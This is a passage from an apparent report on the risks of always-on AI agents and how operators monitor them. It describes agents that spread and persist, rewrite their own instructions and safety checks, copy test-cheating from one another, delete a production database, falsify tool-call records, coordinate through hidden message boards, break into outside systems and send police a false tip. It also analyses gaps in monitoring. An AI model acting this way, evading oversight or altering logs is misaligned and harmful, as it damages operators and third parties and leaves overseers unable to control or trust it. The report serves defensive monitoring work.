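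In two runs, agents made their copies restart automatically without being asked. One registered its copy with the computer's service manager, which restarts programs that stop. The other created a scheduled task that relaunched the copy even after someone killed it. Guan and colleagues suggest that the agents inferred the need for this from their general goal of keeping a copy running. Two cases don't establish a rate, and they are weak evidence of how ordinary assistants behave because these agents had instructions to spread.

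After a break-in, owners need to check services and scheduled tasks as well as running processes, because either can restart a malicious process that has been killed. On an agent server, the scheduler may already contain jobs that the agent created for good reasons, which makes a hostile one easier to miss.

In another run, the researchers accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. When they tried to stop all the copies, they missed one. It still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

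Agents also sometimes edited their own code, for example to remove a safety check that had stopped their copies from starting. So in addition to using the agents' logs, Guan and colleagues had a separate program log in to every machine and look for running copies and other traces. A VPS owner who suspects a compromise has the same reason to check the machine directly.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

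Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents when no outsider is involved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments (the design and analysis were fixed in advance) on 20,111 coding agents, counting each agent once per round in experiments with several rounds. Every agent in the main experiments got a problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

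When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, they could see their teammates' earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. They could still learn a way to pass the test from the rejected code.

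The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end.

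Copying may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%, because some problems could have tempted a whole neighbourhood to cheat. The experiments that changed only what agents saw are better evidence of cause. They also show that warnings need to come early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

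The cheating habit carried over only weakly to later problems. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it hadn't. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mainly reflect its behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

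A shared store of approved work can make the problem last longer. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents at Google DeepMind that worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the program that checked the proofs and saved the trick in its memory. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so fraudulent proofs that passed the faulty check stayed there, and other agents found them when looking for good techniques.

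Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced each other or were already inclined to misbehave. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, and notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How closely the testbeds match real servers

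All the worm experiments ran on systems the researchers controlled. Zhang and colleagues used real OpenClaw software, but simulated the chat channels. Their agents had little other conversation to distract them, and no owner was there to notice an odd request. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

They also project that a worm could infect about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents if owners only occasionally cleaned up infected ones. This assumes that every agent is in contact with five others in each round of interaction. An agent that talks only to its owner has no such contacts, but it could still install a malicious skill.

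The other testbeds also made successful attacks or cheating more likely. Every computer in Guan and colleagues' network had at least one known weakness, and none had active defences. Vaid gave agents tests that they could pass only by cheating, a situation that is probably rare in everyday coding. These choices help researchers study how an attack or a bad habit spreads, but the resulting percentages are a poor guide to the risk on any particular server.

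Newer software will also change the rates, since AgentWorm's figures come from a March release and models from around that time. OpenClaw later moved the heartbeat checklist into a database, but this doesn't break Zha and Wang's sequence, because the agent can still rewrite the checklist.

The example company's server would in one way be easier to attack than the AgentWorm testbed, because the company's agents share a Linux account. A compromised email agent could edit the other agents' instructions directly, unless the owner had restricted the email agent's tools. The testbed's agents shared no files, so the worm had to get each agent to change its own instructions.

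## Destructive actions and silent failures reported by operators

On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS and its hosting company both published accounts of the incident, which can be checked against each other.

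### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an agent that ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which Railway's API carried out without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

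The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

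Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

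Before the incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours but immediately erased those deleted through its API. After the incident, it gave the API the same 48-hour delay. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another customer, eleven days before PocketOS, deleted the wrong volume with the same API request while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The post doesn't mention AI. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery, so owners can't count on getting their data back as PocketOS did.

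A support reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, offers the 48-hour delay for a volume that a customer deletes, but not for one that a customer wipes. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It answered with a list of failings, including "I violated every principle I was given," which Crane presents as a written confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An upset owner who demands an explanation is likely to get an apology, whatever caused the mistake.

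Some of the agent's answer may still be factual. If the session was still open, the agent's earlier commands were in its context and it could restate them. Its motive is harder to establish. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Reasoning recorded before the deletion could support that, but Crane's post doesn't include the agent trace. The agent also overstated the case against itself, because the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and doesn't mention requests to a hosting company.

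| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One `volumeDelete` request with a valid token deleted the volume | Crane and Railway both quote the request |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Railway confirms it |
| The agent was working in staging and hit a credential mismatch | Crane's account |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane's account |
| The agent thought the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's answer afterwards |

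Neither company published the underlying logs in these accounts, so even the first two rows depend on both companies describing their records accurately. Their agreement is more convincing because they have opposite interests. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says he has contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab uses part of his post to promote Railway's tools for agents.

Crane says that every Railway token is effectively root. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make these options obvious. This only partly answers Crane, who wanted tokens limited to particular operations, because a token for the live project alone could presumably still have deleted that project's volume.

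An agent's report of what happened can also be wrong without pressure from an angry owner. The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* cites a study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which deployed agents given impossible constraints invented outside problems and system crashes. Giving them accurate information during the session didn't correct this.

### The same mistake on a rented server

Cursor, a coding tool, found the token on a user's machine rather than a VPS, but it did the damage through the hosting company's API, which accepts a valid token from anywhere. In the example company, all three agents can read the settings file that contains the hosting token. If the coding agent hit a login error at night, it could search for a working key, as Cursor did, and delete the whole server, including the logs of what happened.

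The owner would also react more slowly than Crane, who says he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. An owner who is asleep would lose hours, and a 48-hour delay helps only those who notice within that time.

An agent with access only to email can do similar damage. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. The agent had worked in a test inbox for weeks, but in the real one it lost Yue's instruction to ask for confirmation, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The owner of a VPS would have to stop the agent remotely, by logging in to the server or switching it off through the hosting company.

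Long jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the agent completes all 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Agents correct some of their errors, but they can't undo a permanent deletion.

### Scheduled jobs that stopped

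Most failures that owners of always-on agents describe are much harder to notice. Utting, in *Building My Always On Claude VPS*, ran Claude Code on a Debian virtual machine on a home network, despite the title. Cron started one job at 6 am to summarise AI news and another at 10 am to check on clients. After about two weeks, the login token expired and both jobs stopped. Utting didn't notice for two days, the same length of time that Railway now keeps a deleted volume.

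Before that, the jobs had hung because Claude Code was waiting for somebody to approve its actions. Utting fixed this by turning off the permission checks, and a reader later suggested a login token that stays valid for a year. Both remedies keep jobs running but make the server less safe. Without permission checks, Claude Code can run a destructive command without the owner's approval, and a thief could use a year-long token for months. According to Abdelwahab, the token that Cursor found was also long-lived.

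Canadian Web Hosting ran an OpenClaw agent called Atlas for three weeks on a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory. Atlas ran once an hour for 17 hours a day to write reports about the company's infrastructure. Its login to the model provider could fail, and logging in again didn't help until someone copied the new tokens across, because the login program saved them in one file and OpenClaw read them from another. The company rents out servers and recommends them for OpenClaw, so it has a reason to present such problems as solvable.

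Sometimes a job runs but does nothing useful. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes tests in which the model provider rejected a setting and the test software ignored the error. Every task failed after one call to the model, yet the run finished with a plausible-looking log. Elsewhere in the project, the agent's memory stayed empty because one section of the code never saved anything. An owner who only checked that the program had finished would have missed both failures.

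### Retries and loops

In the live test, Ash left scripts running that had no stopping condition. Owners of OpenClaw agents report loops that started without a tester's involvement. In *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, a heartbeat triggered the agent at 3 am, and instructions in its `SOUL.md` file required it to check the session's size after every response and archive material once the session passed 200,000 tokens. Each check made the session longer, which led to more archiving and more checks. The agent produced 21 responses and used 2.4 million tokens, which cost $1.29, probably too little to trigger a spending alert.

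*How a Silent Cron Loop Burned Through My Entire AI Token Budget* (Mojabi, 2026) describes a setup with several agents and a set of cron jobs that were supposed to run in separate sessions. An outdated setting sent some of the jobs to the main session, and they used up the token budget in 20 minutes. *The Autonomous Agent Trap* (Shifu) describes an OpenClaw agent that made more than 300 model calls a day to check its own health. The check ran every 55 minutes, so each one took at least eleven calls. Shifu discovered this when Google's Gemini service began rejecting requests because the quota had run out.

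A broken outside service can have the same effect. Aurora is an agent that has run on Claude Code on a Linux VPS since February 2026, with a script that wakes it every five minutes. According to a post it wrote about its own operation after more than 90 sessions, Gmail locked its account, and a rule that switches off any service after three failures in a row kept it from wasting dozens of sessions on retries.

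Agents can also slow down over long runs. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that coding agents kept running for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised long conversations to free up space. Restarting the session every hour helped. On an ordinary server, an owner might not notice an idle agent, because a working agent with nothing to report is also silent.

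### Memory that grows or goes stale

Aurora's post ranks growing memory files as the most common failure. The agent keeps adding notes until they leave no room in the context for the current task. Its script now loads the newest files first and limits them to 60% of the context. This keeps the agent working, but an old safety rule could drop out of the context if the agent saved it as an ordinary note.

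The post's history of Aurora's 90 sessions comes from Aurora's own notes and isn't confirmed by a human operator. Aurora starts each session with no memory except what it has written to disk.

A daily OpenClaw user who now rents two servers at $5 a month each reports in *The Complete OpenClaw Architecture That Actually Scales* that the first set of memory files became unusable after ten days. With the second set, the agent would mention a January meeting as if it had happened that morning. At Canadian Web Hosting, Atlas's memory file still listed 27 reports as awaiting review days after the company had delivered them, and the agent kept trying to write them again. The company now makes it check the current state of its work at the start of every heartbeat. Repeating a report wastes money, but an agent that deletes files according to an old list could remove something its owner still needs.

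Having the right information in its context doesn't always help an agent. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a software project that has used Claude Code since January 2026 and now has about 633,000 lines of code. Early on, Claude Code proposed building a component that already existed in three consecutive sessions, even though the design documents were in the context each time.

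### Agents that edited their own instructions

Canadian Web Hosting marked two of Atlas's instruction files as read-only and named the one person allowed to change them. Atlas changed both during the three weeks. In one, it altered the report formatting rules, reasoning that a template system would handle the styling. No such system existed, so the change would have broken every later report. Its edits to the other file, the heartbeat checklist, were mostly improvements, but the company hadn't asked for them either.

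The label was only text in a file that the agent had permission to edit. The company has since made root the owner of the files, so the agent's account can read them but not write to them. It also regularly compares them with saved copies. The comparison is still useful because on Linux an account that can write to a folder can usually replace a file there even if it can't edit the file itself, and an agent with `sudo` can change the permissions back.

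An agent can also change its own behaviour by accident. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an assistant based on OpenClaw that finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes in `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent treated the file as a notepad, but OpenClaw used it as the heartbeat checklist. Text in the file activated the heartbeat instructions, so for 13 hours the model answered every message from its owner with the silence code `HEARTBEAT_OK`. The gateway discarded the code each time, so the owner received nothing. The checklist was later moved out of that file, which should prevent this particular accident.

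### Eight weeks of silent failures

Wu's study is the most detailed of these accounts. It covers 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 on one Mac, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs. All 22 went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks reported no problems. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures.

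The longest failure lasted 60 days, during which macOS blocked scheduled backup jobs from writing to an external disk. It also blocked some of the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A Linux server doesn't have this restriction, but a monitoring program without the right permissions can produce equally misleading results there. In another case, the gateway was down for nine hours and three alarms failed, one of them because a quiet-hours filter also silenced the emergency channel.

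In four incidents, the system turned an error into a believable message. In one, an encoding fault caused a job to save error messages instead of research notes. A model then summarised them, and the owner received a confident report of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, the software had saved a system alert in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told the owner to give the scheduler full access to the disk. No attacker had written that advice, but following it would have weakened the machine's security.

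Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have prevented it. None could have done so fully, though the checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of a repeat in 13 cases. Wu and Claude were best placed to judge this, but neither was independent, and Claude had helped build the system and drafted the paper. Wu warns that the figures describe one system with an unusually attentive owner.

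### Incident collections and the missing denominator

It is hard to estimate how often agents cause damage from collections of incidents, because the entries depend on what people notice and choose to report. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups press reports under numbered incidents. The PocketOS deletion is number 1469 in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. One of the press reports reproduced there dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. A tally of these entries would count one incident several times, with some of the facts wrong or out of date.

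Such a collection is likely to include a dramatic deletion at a company with paying customers, but not two days without a morning news summary. Unnoticed failures can't appear in a collection or a blog post, and people whose agents work without trouble have little reason to write about it. These biases have opposite effects, so it isn't possible to say whether published stories make agents look more or less reliable than they are.

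The stories are still good evidence that a failure can happen and, where the owner kept records, of how it happened. Expired logins and overgrown memory affected both Claude Code and OpenClaw, which suggests that a bug in one program isn't the cause. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many agents were running, for how long, and how many failures their owners missed.

Helwig is one of the few operators to publish the total number of runs along with the number of failures. Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, the project recorded 78,933 runs of hooks, small programs that Claude Code starts automatically at set points in a session. Of these, 85 failed, or about one in 930. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks, so a newly installed system is likely to have a higher failure rate than this average. The figure covers only the software that manages the agent's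 memory, and it leaves out any hook that crashed before recording that it had started. It also doesn't count the agent's own mistakes, such as proposing the same component three times.

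## What investigations of large agent fleets found about monitoring

Wu took up to 60 days to notice failures among about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. Organisations that run thousands of agents have security staff, commercial monitoring tools and much fuller records, but several also found out late what their agents had done. Their accounts, published between late 2025 and October 2026, describe which records existed, who looked at them and what first raised the alarm.

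None of these cases involved OpenClaw. Most happened during training or tests of hacking ability, often with the usual safety filters switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a personal assistant would misbehave. The findings about records apply more directly, because a rented server also has agent traces, host logs and network logs.

### A firewall alert during ROME's training

A team linked to Alibaba built ROME, a model for coding and command-line work. During part of its training, agents practised tasks by running code in sandboxes on cloud servers. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from those servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some looked like attempts to explore the internal network.

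The team first suspected an ordinary cause, such as an outside intruder or a faulty network rule, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and agent traces, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had taken actions that nobody requested. In one case, it had opened a tunnel to an outside address. It had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

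The agent traces contained the commands but didn't trigger the alert. The training software turns each trace into a single score, and a score for completing a task may not reflect what else the agent did. The firewall detected the traffic but couldn't identify the agent run behind it, so the team needed both records to find the cause. The paper gives no dates for the first violation or the first alert, so the length of the delay is unknown.

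### Four warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they all installed software from one shared package repository. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other messages there.

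In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes four occasions when its staff or tools noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
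| 5 July | The repository had crashed under the agents' activity | Responders found that agents had taken it over, then shut it down and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

By 8 July, the agents had a new message board in the rebuilt repository. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so the last alert came too late to prevent the break-in.

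Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

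On 27 June, the security tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source. They then had to judge whether agents leaving each other notes counted as a security incident, which OpenAI's procedures didn't clearly cover. A hacking test is also expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so a real problem is easy to dismiss. Even after the repository crashed, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand why the message board mattered.

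The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the break-in also began on a Saturday. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a factor. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI already had an AI system that read agents' reasoning and actions, but had mainly used it on internal coding agents rather than on training and test runs. The news site AINews had reported that less than 0.1% of agent activity went unmonitored by this system. That figure appears to count only the coding agents, so it would not include the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

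OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and test runs. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for, and an earlier alert had not led anyone to stop the tests. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

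### Why reading one agent at a time misses a group

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most were not involved in the attack.

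A single agent's trace contains the messages that the agent wrote and read, but not what other agents did with them. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the others. A reviewer who read only that agent's trace would see the discovery but not the later use, and the trace of an agent that used the credentials might not show where they had come from.

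The agents also divided up work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often split and passed on. In a random sample of 30 traces, METR found nine agents that had received work that originated with that coordinator. Some agents agreed to run experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Viewed on its own, such a run could look like an ordinary crash.

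Individual traces were still informative. Many agents wrote openly about their discovery, including one that wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Anyone who read that agent's reasoning would have learned that the board existed, but not how many agents were using it or what the group was trying to do. Vaid's experiments could measure how cheating spread because they recorded which teammates' work each agent had seen. Ordinary agent logs don't necessarily include this.

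### How METR reconstructed the activity

METR had two main sources. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board, from which it recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 agent traces, many of them millions of tokens long. It linked messages to traces by looking for the action in a trace that had produced a given message.

The traces had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, it searched for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that gaps in their traces reduced the share it could see to a little over 90%. Some gaps arose when a container reset wiped the latest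 part of an agent's trace. Agents also exchanged some information through services other than the board.

The traces were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them, or about 7%, so the recorded command or result differed from the real one. METR found only small, obvious experiments with falsification, meant to fool an automatic grader rather than human investigators, but it warns that it could have missed subtler changes.

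OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's discovery of the false results in traces that OpenAI had supplied. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report was outside the agreed scope of METR's work.

The investigation also depended heavily on AI. Three people could not read 1,300 such traces in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, particularly since some of the attacking agents had run on the same model.

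METR's investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July and left out how OpenAI responded to the incident. The account of the four warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. In a separate review published in October 2026, METR found gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

### Searching months of old logs

After the break-in, OpenAI began searching older records for other unauthorised activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI describes the cause as "misaligned agent activity", which is broader than a break-in, so the figure is not a count of hacked organisations.

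OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of records of its agents' activity at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian. One finding was that agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, along with historical bushfire data that was not public. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and informed the Australian state's government after a 48-hour review.

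Outsiders discovered some of the activity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki with little traffic as a message board for about two months, according to a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. Searching the agents' traces for signs of a break-in might miss this, because anyone is allowed to edit the wiki.

### Anthropic's widening search

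OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

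The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had kept the agent traces, which it calls transcripts, but acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them and the network logs more thoroughly. It says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

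The first search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic reports in a later assessment that it noticed the omission in August, while preparing transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The missing batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. By then, Anthropic had already told the public about the other three.

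Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't miss many similar cases. But finding the four known incidents is a limited test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The initial scan would also miss harmful actions that left no sign of internet access, such as deleting files on the agent's own machine.

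Anthropic also revised its explanation of the models' behavior. In July, it reported that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, a conclusion based largely on Claude repeatedly writing this in its reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements. In the most serious case, clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change Claude Mythos 5's actions unless that evidence was unambiguous.

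When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, one that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same statements led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate monitor designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### When internet access is part of the job

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false witness account of an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

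Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. Counting from 18 July, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. The September date comes from press coverage, but it fits the police department's complaint about a two-month delay.

A firewall like the one that flagged ROME would have helped little here, because the model's job was to visit unfamiliar websites. The log recorded the submission, but someone had to read the text to see that it was false. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

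The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also allowed internet access during a hacking test. Its general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. The institute later identified 19 actions outside the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

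Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in such incidents was that "they weren't being monitored". His explanation fits the tests at Anthropic and the institute better than those at OpenAI, where tools raised alerts and people investigated them before the break-in.

### Delays and monitoring gaps

| Case | How the operator found out | Delay |
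|---|---|---|
| ROME | Cloud firewall | Not published |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | Security alert, then contact with Hugging Face | 9 days after the break-in began |
| OpenAI, New South Wales website | Search of old logs | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, January incident | Preparing transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
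| Anthropic, false police tip | Test logs | 72 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | General network monitoring | Not reported |

The table can't show whether network monitoring was faster than searching old logs, because the delay is unknown in the two cases where monitoring raised the first alarm. It also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which would have the longest delays.

These cases involve six kinds of monitoring gap:

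- Some activity never reaches the monitor (missing coverage). A log can also stop recording without anyone noticing. After a software change in November 2025, OpenAI lost some entries from the audit logs it provides to business customers. It discovered this in February 2026 after customers complained, because it had no alert for a drop in the number of entries.
- A log records an action but not which agent took it (unclear attribution). OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credentials for the package repository, so a login there did not identify the agent.
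- Nobody connects the records of different agents (no view across agents). OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, even if each agent's own actions look minor.
- Someone reads the record only after the harm has happened (delay).
- A reviewer accepts the agent's own explanation (reliance on self-reports). Ash's false report of a deleted email in the live test could have misled its owner in this way.
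- The agent can change the record (logs the agent can alter). By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the repository that held their messages. METR's copy dates from the following day, so it could not rule out late edits. The agents had also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool, although OpenAI reports no tampering with them.

The alert of 27 June fits none of these categories. A tool recorded the activity, and people reviewed it two weeks before the break-in and knew which test was responsible. Better logs would not have helped unless someone had also decided in advance what should stop a test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends setting such thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning and use of credentials, with a planned response to each.

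### The same gaps on a small server

The example company has only three agents, so its owner could read their traces without a team of analysts. At OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval, the three agents would wake up to 144 times a day between them, and most of those turns would be short. The owner could also check the shared folder, which has the same role as the package repository did at OpenAI. When one agent passes a file to another through the folder, neither agent's trace contains the full exchange. The owner would have to match the two traces, which is much easier than matching 1,300.

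All three agents share one Linux account, so the owner is no better able than OpenAI to tell which agent took an action. To link a suspicious connection to one agent, as ROME's team did, the owner would need exact times in the agent traces and a log of the server's outgoing connections. Many owners probably don't keep such a log.

The biggest difference is that a small company usually has no security team. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on a Saturday, though they misjudged it. On the example server, a similar alert might go to an inbox that the owner doesn't open until Monday. It might instead go to the inbox that the email agent manages, where the agent could read a warning about itself before any person does.

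The owner also cannot count on a victim to complain. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but it has its own security staff. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the police had filed the false tip as spam.

Old logs may also be missing when the owner needs them. OpenAI and Anthropic could search for incidents from months earlier because they had kept the records. Many Linux servers delete ordinary system logs after about four weeks unless the owner changes the settings. Four of the five known delays between an incident and its discovery were longer than that. An owner who found out equally late might still have the agent's saved conversations, but would have no independent record to check them against. Keeping copies of the logs for a year on another machine that the agents have no credentials for would cost a small company little.

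## Tests of access controls for agent servers

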